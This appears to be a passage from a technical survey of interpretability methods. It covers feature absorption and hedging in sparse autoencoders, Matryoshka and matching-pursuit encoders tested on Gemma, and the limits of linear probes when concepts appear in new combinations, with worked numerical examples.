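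For a single word, then, the researcher may need to check only one competing latent. But it is hard to know which one, because any latent for a specific word could have absorbed that word's first letter.

### Hedging, where the rival has no latent

Using a smaller SAE reduces absorption but worsens hedging, a problem Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. If a feature without its own latent is correlated with one that has a latent, training mixes some of the first feature into the second feature's latent. Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption.

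The simplest case has two features at right angles and only one latent. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 appears only on a fifth of those. The latent learned mostly feature 1, plus about a quarter as much of feature 2. We can check this figure for an SAE that has no biases and uses the same direction to encode and decode. If f1 and f2 are the two feature directions, a latent along f1 misses all of feature 2, which leaves an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent to f1 + 0.24·f2 lowers the error to its minimum, 0.038. The reconstruction then includes a little of feature 2 when feature 1 appears alone, but misses less of feature 2 when both are present.

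Hedging requires only a correlation between features. The latent learned feature 1 correctly when the two features were independent, but it also included a negative component of feature 2 when they were negatively correlated.

To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and checked whether the old dictionary directions moved along the new ones. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. For comparison, they trained a copy without the extra latents, and they subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging fell sharply as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. In one case, a single new latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to the HTML attribute used to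 link them.

A hedged latent responds too much when the correlated feature is present, which is the opposite of an absorbed latent's error. Hedging is also harder to correct because the competing latent is missing from the dictionary, whereas with absorption a researcher can find it there.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption through their nested dictionaries. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the dictionaries came in five sizes. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training objective sums the five reconstruction errors.

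Suppose the smallest dictionary contains latent 1 from the earlier example but not latent 2. If latent 1 is active on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs f1 but not f2, so its squared error is 1. If latent 1 is inactive, it reconstructs neither, and the error rises to 2. Absorption still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now increases the small dictionary's error. This remedy changes only the training, so the SAE needs no competition between latents at run time.

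Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had one for "Lily".

On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. The share of activation variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs and also found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, the only design whose absorption barely worsened as the SAEs got larger.

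The inner dictionaries are small, however, so they are prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so they tried to balance the two by adjusting how much the inner dictionaries counted in training. In a simulation with one general and three specific features, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the full weight nearly cancelled both errors. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several other scores and kept absorption low. But one weight per level can't balance every pair of features, and both problems remained.

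According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use Matryoshka training for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs should have fewer absorbed words than the SAE with latent 6510, but perhaps more mixing in their most general latents.

### Penalties and trees

Jin and colleagues attribute absorption to objectives that count active latents one input at a time, and they add a penalty that compares inputs. For each latent, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch, then adds the results for pairs of latents. In the 100-token example, with directions of length 1, full absorption lowers total activity from 30 to 27.1, so an ordinary penalty favors absorption. The new penalty discourages it because full absorption raises that penalty from 7.24 to 7.63.

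This sum alone would still favour partial absorption, with a minimum of 7.07 when latent 2 takes over a third of f1. Jin and colleagues also multiply the sum by the squared cosine between the two directions, which is zero when there is no absorption. They apply the product only to each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, so that unrelated features don't merge. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. They report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

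*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the implication into the encoder. Each specific latent has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is. If "short" were the child of "starts with S", it could not be active while "starts with S" was silent. A latent's value therefore depends on another latent, as in an inference code, but the parent permits activity instead of suppressing it. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, or better.

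The method depends on assigning the right parents, and co-occurrence alone is not enough to identify them. In one Tree SAE, a latent with no clear meaning was active on about 20% of tokens and looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. In another, a latent for words about time was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a probe for the specific concept.

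### Disagreements about what to count

The original test counts a case as absorption only if none of the letter's latents activate and one other latent has by far the largest effect, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model answers. Karvonen and colleagues inspected examples that the original test had missed, then broadened it to cover partial and shared absorption at every layer.

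Papers define absorption differently, so their absorption rates are not directly comparable. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption only if the largest contributor supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe, and it extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. First letters are a narrow basis for judging a whole dictionary, and Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a smaller model that may represent spelling less robustly. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks did not test the absorption score, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure, not overall quality.

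*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for nearly the opposite case, in which a general direction such as "fruit" replaces the separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose k specific features are active together and each adds a component of length α to the shared direction. Encoding them separately adds kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. Using only the shared direction adds λ plus an error of kα², so it gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two active features the threshold is 2α², and for a single feature the shared direction never gives a lower loss. A token is normally only one word, so this theory does not predict that "starts with S" will replace "short". It is compatible with the first-letter results, where the general latent is the one that fails to activate.

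## Matching pursuit encoders on Gemma

With Matryoshka training or penalties that discourage absorption, each latent's value still depends on one projection. A more direct remedy is to change the encoder so that latents compete to explain each activation, and then check whether they become easier to use. Matching pursuit, an algorithm published by Mallat and Zhang in 1993, is one of the simplest ways to create this competition.

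### Picking and subtracting

Matching pursuit builds a code one latent at a time. It keeps track of a remainder, the part of the activation that the code doesn't yet explain, which at the start is the whole activation. Each step has three parts:

1. Take the inner product of the remainder with every dictionary direction.
2. Pick the latent with the largest inner product and add that number to the latent's value.
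3. Multiply the latent's direction by the same number and subtract the result from the remainder.

For directions of length 1, a step that picks direction d changes the remainder from r to r − (d·r)d. A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) repeats this step, often a fixed number of times, and learns only a dictionary, with no separate encoder weights.

The table shows what the subtraction achieves for two inputs, using the directions from the opening example, f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.8, 0.6).

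| Input | Step | Inner product with f1 | Inner product with f2 | Latent picked | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 | (0, 0) |
| f1 + 0.5 f2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 | (0, 0.3) |
| f1 + 0.5 f2 | 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 2 | (−0.144, 0.192) |

On the input f2, matching pursuit picks latent 2 first, and latent 2 accounts for the whole input. Nothing remains to be explained, so matching pursuit never picks latent 1, whereas the feedforward unit wrongly gave it a value of 0.7. Matching pursuit also gets the earlier TopK example right, picking feature 2 and then feature 3 at their exact strengths.

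The second input is a mixture, which the method handles badly. It selects latent 1 first and assigns it all the evidence that the two directions share. The final code is 1.4 and 0.18, although the true strengths are 1 and 0.5. A third step would change nothing, because the remainder's inner product is negative with f1 and zero with f2. Sparse coding with a penalty of 0.1 gives 0.94 and 0.44, which is much closer. Yet the matching pursuit code reproduces the input well, leaving only 3% of its squared length unexplained.

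A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) corrects this by recalculating the values of all the latents picked so far after every step. It would recover 1 and 0.5 exactly. Neither version drops a latent it has picked, so a bad first choice stays in the code.

### The case for matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MP-SAE for features that form a hierarchy. Earlier research had suggested that a general concept's direction is at right angles to those of its more specific versions, while the directions of specific concepts of the same kind can overlap. The MP-SAE suits this arrangement because its encoder subtracts each feature it selects before choosing the next. Subtracting the right specific concept removes the false evidence for others of the same kind and leaves the evidence for the general concept unchanged.

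The researchers tested this on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 general ones, three of which had three specific versions each. Standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged specific concepts with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true directions did not have. Only the MP-SAE recovered both relationships. It did so when the siblings' overlap was low or moderate, but began to fail when the overlap was high.

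Results on four vision models gave further support. With the same number of active latents, MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other designs. Their dictionaries had more overlap overall, but the latents they selected for any one image overlapped less. This is the desired effect of competition, since the dictionary can contain two similar features without both becoming active on the same input.

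Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why one-pass encoders tend not to learn such dictionaries. A single pass is guaranteed to find the right latents only if all the overlaps are small, so one-pass training favours directions nearly at right angles to each other. They also trained MP-SAEs on images of handwritten digits, where latents picked in the early steps looked like whole digits and later ones added individual pen strokes.

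None of this shows that MP-SAEs are better for language models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives only preliminary evidence on language, and it presents the MP-SAE as a way to study one kind of structure, without claiming it is a better design.

### The test on Gemma-2-2B

In December 2025, one of BeFOND's developers compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Every SAE had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens. The developer compared them at two matched levels of sparsity, about 85 and 265 active latents per token. Vafaii and colleagues later summarised the comparison.

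The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best at both levels, and the Matryoshka SAEs worst. But on sparse probing, all the MP-SAEs did notably worse than the ordinary designs, both with one latent and with sixteen. They also had much more absorption, a problem one might have expected a hierarchical encoder to solve. The Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption.

Training was also slow, because each step of matching pursuit takes about as much computation as an ordinary SAE's entire encoding, and the steps have to run one after another. The main MP-SAEs needed around a day on one processor, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. A version limited to exactly 85 steps trained more than three times faster than the main MP-SAEs, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

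The developer advised against trying MP-SAEs first for practical interpretability, but cautioned that a few SAEs on one model were not a rigorous analysis. The probing result deserves more trust than the absorption result because it used a set of tasks that Chanin later found to be the most reliable of the SAE benchmarks in the audit. On synthetic data, an SAE's rank on a similar one-latent task correlated at 0.70 with its rank on recovering the true directions. The absorption test had no such check, and something specific to MP-SAEs might distort it.

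Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same split between reconstruction and latent quality on SynthSAEBench. They trained each design with five random seeds at every sparsity level. MP-SAEs again had the best reconstruction, but their directions matched the true features poorly and their latents were active at the wrong times. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best latents, with a peak detection score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained with labels.

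### How better reconstruction can come from worse features

SAE training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction but doesn't measure whether the language model uses the learned directions. A more capable encoder can therefore improve its score either by finding the directions the model uses or by finding others that give an accurate reconstruction in fewer steps.

Absorption is one such shortcut, and matching pursuit makes it easier. In the earlier "short" example, f1 stood for "starts with S" and f2 for whatever is specific to the word. With the correct dictionary, matching pursuit encodes "short" in two steps, one for each direction. If training replaces f2 with the direction of f1 + f2, a single step reconstructs the whole activation, and the general latent doesn't activate. "Snake" needs one step with either dictionary. An ordinary SAE's encoder must also learn to keep the general latent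 off for "short", but an MP-SAE's subtraction step does this automatically, so changing the dictionary is enough.

This fits the Gemma results but not the artificial tree, where the MP-SAE avoided absorption. Scale may explain the difference. A tree of 20 concepts offers few useful combinations, while a language model's activations contain many words and phrases that could each save a step.

Chance overlap between features gives the encoder another shortcut to accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions in their benchmark from 1,536 down to 256. Having fewer dimensions forces the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, most designs reconstructed the activations less accurately, but MP-SAEs became more accurate even as their directions and detection scores got worse. The researchers concluded that the MP-SAE encoder was fitting the overlap itself.

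A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the remainder is a random vector and the dictionary holds 4,096 random directions, so no latent is meaningfully related to it. The best match will still explain about 5% of the remainder's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. An MP-SAE that takes 25 steps per input can select such a match at every step, each time improving the reconstruction by activating a latent that means nothing for that input.

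One-pass SAEs can also reconstruct well with the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Researchers may still be tempted to optimise for reconstruction accuracy, because it distinguished between SAEs more consistently than any other measure in Chanin's audit.

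BeFOND's latents also compete, and it beat the standard designs at the same layer of Gemma, so competition in general is not necessarily the problem either. However, BeFOND's learning rule may account for much of its advantage.

### Better codes from a frozen dictionary

In an MP-SAE, the encoder shapes the dictionary during training. Running a competitive encoder on a fixed dictionary separates the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, because the directions can no longer change to suit the encoder. Mendoza-Smith (2026) did this in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* with an SAE designed to save memory. Each of its 16,384 directions can use only a small, randomly chosen set of the activation's 2,048 coordinates, such as 7 or 30.

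Mendoza-Smith trained these SAEs with a normal TopK encoder, then froze the dictionary and replaced the encoder with OMP. The score below measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if the model does as well as with the original activation and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. The small ordinary SAE has 240 latents, which gives it as many learned dictionary values as the 30-coordinate version.

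| Model and dictionary | Trained encoder | OMP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 7 coordinates | 0.828 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 30 coordinates | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, small ordinary SAE | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 7 coordinates | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 30 coordinates | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, small ordinary SAE | 0.767 | 0.772 |

With 30 coordinates, OMP cut the restricted SAE's gap to the small ordinary SAE from 0.060 to 0.007 on Llama and put the restricted SAE slightly ahead on Qwen. A full-sized ordinary SAE with its trained encoder still did much better, at 0.983 on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama. With 7 coordinates, OMP closed just under half of the gap to the full-sized SAE on Qwen and about a third on Llama. The small ordinary SAEs gained almost nothing from OMP, as expected, since 240 directions in 2,048 dimensions can easily have little overlap.

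These gains are in fidelity, or how closely the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, which depends on the sum of the active directions. In the mixture of f1 and f2, matching pursuit got the sum almost right while making one latent 40% too strong and the other 64% too weak. These errors are tolerable if the goal is to replace an activation without harming the model, but they will mislead anyone who reads latent 2 on its own. Mendoza-Smith asked two language models to rate the coherence of some latents, but those ratings used the trained encoder, so they can't show whether OMP's codes are easier to interpret. OMP is also slow, at about 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million.

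Other results with fixed dictionaries are mixed. According to Vafaii and colleagues, *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* found that refining the codes of a BatchTopK SAE improved reconstruction but barely changed its probing scores. On Pythia-160M, though, iterative inference made probes more selective and generally improved interventions. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what the researcher uses the latents for.

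The benefit of recomputing codes also depends on the dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used per-sample sparse coding to recompute the codes of trained SAEs on synthetic data. For a ReLU SAE whose directions closely matched the true ones, the correlation between its codes and the true codes rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE that had learned the wrong directions, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

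Choi and colleagues then used per-sample sparse coding throughout training. They recalculated the active latents' values without the sparsity penalty, as OMP does, and penalised very similar directions that were active on the same input. Their method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including some where the standard designs failed. On vision and language models, its separate training runs also agreed with one another more, on average, than those of six other SAE designs. Competition during training can produce a good dictionary when something stops the directions from merging. But the synthetic features occurred independently, so no feature implied another, and the test could not show whether the method would absorb a general feature into a specific one.

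## Linear probes when familiar concepts appear in new combinations

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples instead of relying on a learned dictionary, but its output is still one weighted sum of the activation, so it can't subtract a competing feature on some inputs and ignore it on others. Training fixes any correction for competing features based on which concepts appeared together in the examples, so the correction can be wrong when the same concepts later appear in other combinations.

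### What a probe's weights mean

Neuroscientists have long trained linear classifiers on recordings with many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used very small examples in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to show that the channels with the largest weights may not carry the signal.

Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves exactly the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's because it removes the disturbance.

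Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter, and they call the signal's actual strength in each channel its pattern. To get from one to the other, they multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of the data and divide by the variance of the filter's output. If the signal and the disturbance are independent and each has a variance of 1, channel 1 has a variance of 2, channel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The product is

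(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

The output's variance is 1, so (1, 0) is the pattern, and it correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone.

An irrelevant channel can receive the largest weight. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight as channel 1. Its output correlates at 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

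*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the same distinction to concept directions in deep networks. In its simulations, a distractor turned the classifier's weights away from the concept's true direction, but the pattern still matched it. Researchers should therefore use the filter to detect a concept and the pattern to add it to an activation. Adding (1, −1) to the two channels above would add two units of signal and remove one unit of disturbance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common steering method that adds the difference between the average activations with and without a property. For a yes-or-no label, that difference is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, so it is a pattern.

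If the target concept often occurs with another concept, its covariance pattern includes some of the other concept's direction. For example, harmful requests and alarming vocabulary usually appear together, so a steering vector for "harmful request" could also add alarming vocabulary.

### Represented but not accessible

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a similar distinction for language models. Each feature has a representation vector, which it adds to the activation, and a probe vector, which a reader multiplies by the activation to measure the feature. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their representation vectors. They are linearly accessible if fixed probe vectors recover their strengths to within a small error. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

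With only two features in a plane, a linear probe can measure one correctly however strong the other is. For the directions f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.8, 0.6) from the opening example, the probe vector for feature 1 is (1, −1.33), which has an inner product of 1 with f1 and 0 with f2. The competing unit 1 has the same effective weights when both units are active. When unit 2 is inactive, unit 1's weights return to f1, but the probe's weights stay the same.

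Correcting a probe for one feature can make it respond to another. Suppose a third feature has direction (0, −1), at right angles to f1. A probe that simply used f1 would give it a reading of zero, but the probe corrected for feature 2 gives it a reading of 1.33, higher than for feature 1 at full strength.

Garg and colleagues prove that even nearly parallel representation vectors can be linearly accessible, provided that each feature's probe vector is almost at right angles to the other features' representation vectors. Overlap between two features' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe can separate them. Separating nearly parallel features requires long vectors, however, and a long probe vector also amplifies noise. If all the vectors have length 1 and the error is close to zero, each probe vector must match its own feature's direction and different features must be at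 right angles.

### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues estimate that for a million concepts with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

The estimates come from formulas that describe only how the requirements grow. With m concepts and k of them active, the nonlinear requirement grows as k·log(m/k), and the linear one grows at least as fast as k²·log(m/k)/log k. Getting 920 and 20,000 from these formulas requires setting the unknown constants to one. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a constant of about 2 for nonlinear recovery, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. They give no estimate for linear recovery, where the constant also depends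 on the error tolerance.

The linear formula also covers the worst case, since it requires every probe to be accurate for every possible set of 100 active concepts, including sets where all the interference has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that if the directions are random, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log m is enough, with high probability, for any one set of active concepts. This is roughly the same growth rate as for nonlinear recovery.

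The earlier estimate of interference between random directions shows how much this matters. With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, 100 of them active, and the same threshold of 0.8, probes would detect about 90 of the active concepts and produce one false alarm every six or seven inputs. That is good performance at a fifth of the supposed requirement. In the worst case, though, 100 overlaps of typical size (1/64) all have the same sign and add up to 1.6, more than the concept itself contributes.

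Real inputs fall in between, because related concepts do not have random directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Each concept then raises the probe's reading for the other, which helps as long as they appear together. In a phrase like "Christmas in July", the probe has to detect Christmas without December.

Garg and colleagues show that giving the probe a bias and a nonlinear output doesn't significantly change how many features it can read. Their lower bound therefore also applies to a standard SAE encoder and to any single neuron in the model's next layer, which reads the activation through one weighted sum. A concept that is represented but not linearly accessible would be hard for the model to use in one step, although several layers together could recover it.

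### One missing pair

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use three concepts in two dimensions to show how a probe can classify every training example correctly and then fail on new combinations. At most two concepts are active at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The probe has to decide whether the strength of concept 1, z1, is above 0.5. Its training examples contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and its test examples contain concepts 1 and 3.

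We can follow the arithmetic when the three directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. To be right whenever concepts 1 and 2 appear together, the probe must ignore concept 2 completely, so its weights must be at right angles to concept 2's direction. In a plane this leaves only one possible line for the weights. Scaled so that concept 1 counts in full, the probe gives these readings:

| Active concepts | In training | Probe's reading |
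|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | z1 |
| 2 and 3 | yes | −z3 |
| 1 and 3 | no | z1 − z3 |

The probe subtracts the strength of concept 3. This did no harm in training, where concept 3 appeared only when concept 1 was absent and the right answer was always "no". When the two concepts appear together, the probe's reading exceeds 0.5 only if z1 exceeds z3 by more than 0.5. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases it should, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. All the errors are misses, so if the threshold marked something dangerous, the probe would label those inputs safe.

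The size of the loss depends on the geometry. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the case where concept 1's direction is twice as long as the others. At the same angles, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%.

Sparse coding gets all these cases right because this is the earlier arrangement, in which every point in the plane has exactly one code. Adding examples of the missing pair to the probe's training data would reveal the problem but would not produce a perfect probe, because in a plane the probe's weights cannot ignore both concept 2 and concept 3.

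*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if a representation is exactly the sum of separate parts from two concepts, a linear classifier needs to see each value of a concept in only two combinations to handle all the others. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider models whose linear readouts transfer to every unseen combination and agree when trained on different valid sets of combinations. They prove that, under standard training, each concept in such a model must contribute its own part to a sum, with the directions of different concepts at right angles.

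Uselis and colleagues found only part of this structure in three families of vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Models with more of this structure were better at recognising concepts in unseen combinations. Their example of a hard case is an image of a person on top of a cat, when training images mostly show cats on people. They did not test language models, but the result suggests that researchers could check any labelled pair of concepts by measuring how close their directions are to a right angle.

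### Tests with withheld combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then ran the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts, usually with 10 active at a time and always with fewer dimensions than concepts. The task was again to decide whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5. The probe's training data included every concept, but concept 1 appeared there only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test data, it appeared only with concepts from the second half.

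The study compared an ordinary probe on the activations with several ways of inferring a sparse code. It trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each method's codes to keep the comparison fair.

Per-sample inference with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size. The information was therefore still in the activations, and sparse coding could recover it. Nobody has the true dictionary of a language model, so the more realistic test was per-sample inference with a learned dictionary. It beat the probe by 0.92 to 0.83 with up to 500 concepts, then fell behind as the number grew. (The paper's conclusion puts the limit at 1,000.)

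The learned dictionary also needed enough data. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the correlation between its codes and the true concepts rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the dictionary scored 0.88 on the new combinations, compared with 0.68 for the probe. SAE codes did worse than the probe no matter how much data the SAEs had.

With 10,000 concepts, the learned dictionary's correlation with the true concepts fell to about 0.3. The correlation was about equally low on familiar and new combinations, so it fell because the method had failed to learn the right directions, not because the combinations were new.

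A linear readout of the activations did much worse by this measure. Its correlation with the true concepts averaged only 0.07 across all 10,000. But on new combinations, its output for concept 1 still had an AUC of about 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear readout can therefore detect one chosen concept well even when it recovers the full set poorly. However, the readout had labels for concept 1, which gave it an advantage over the unsupervised methods.

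### Keeping the SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder

An SAE can fail because its encoder computes the wrong code from an activation or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To tell these causes apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with per-sample inference, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code.

Neither version helped much. The correlation with the true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, as it had with the original encoders. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95 where dictionary learning worked. Changing the sparsity penalty brought only modest gains. With 5,000 concepts, the best setting raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. According to an appendix, the replacement brought small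 but fairly consistent improvements on new combinations.

The dictionary was therefore the main limit. Its directions had about the right lengths but pointed the wrong way, so rescaling them changed nothing. With 5,000 concepts and 10 active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which roughly 1% were correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but almost all were the wrong ones. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding that recomputing the codes helped an SAE with good directions but not one with bad directions.

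TopK was the exception with 100 concepts. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes correlated at about 0.87 with the true concepts even on new combinations. Starting sparse coding from this dictionary raised the score to 0.94 in five rounds of dictionary learning, while a random start took about 50. The advantage disappeared with 5,000 concepts.

Even with a good dictionary, the encoder would still have trouble with new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues returned to the example with three concepts in two dimensions and added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The SAE then reconstructed the concepts almost perfectly on familiar pairs but got the missing pair completely wrong, because it represented every input using only combinations from its training data. O'Neill and colleagues had found that a hidden layer greatly improved an SAE's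 labelling scores, but their test did not withhold combinations. A more powerful encoder can reduce the amortisation gap on familiar data by learning which concepts normally go together, but relying on those patterns causes errors when concepts appear in new combinations.

### Probes and SAEs on language models

The methods differ much less on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared them on eight text-classification datasets using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and three training runs per method.

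| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was 0.17 percentage points. If each test set had 1,000 texts, as in the same study's tests on the smaller model Pythia-70M, that lead would be fewer than two texts per dataset. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding scored 92.38%, and the probe and the SAE both scored 92.21%.

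None of these datasets withholds a combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark for natural language does. The Gemma results show that sparse coding works with a dictionary of realistic size, but no one yet knows whether it would beat a probe on new combinations in a language model.

Their test follows an earlier, much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets using Gemma-2-9B and repeated their core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE probe, they chose the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic classifier on them. They hoped that a basis of meaningful latents would help when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

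When the best of several methods was chosen for each dataset by validation score, adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the average test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions, SAE probes also won on individual datasets but brought no overall gain.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight datasets in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally performed better than SAE probes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text, and it did not activate on the French translation of the phrase. It may have represented the English words instead of the idea,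 or a different latent may have represented the idea in French.

Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved the SAE probes on two of the three tasks examined, but the improvement was much smaller than the drop in performance caused by the change of text. Most of that drop came from relevant latents that stopped activating.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* interprets these results as a failure of current SAEs, so sparse coding with a better dictionary might still beat probes. The synthetic tests support this interpretation. But the probes in both studies had labels for the exact task, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a probe. An ordinary probe is still the sensible first choice for a researcher who has good labels and a single concept to detect.

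Flaws in a dataset can also distort what a probe learns. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE latent that responded to ungrammatical text matched the vote better than an ordinary probe on the activations did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. In another dataset, AI-written text usually ended with a full stop while human-written text more often ended with a space, and the ordinary probe responded most strongly to punctuation.

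### Newer evidence on changed conditions

Probes for truth were an early case of this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that researchers found these probes failed on simple negations. One suggested explanation was that the probes had learned other features that correlated with truth in the training statements.

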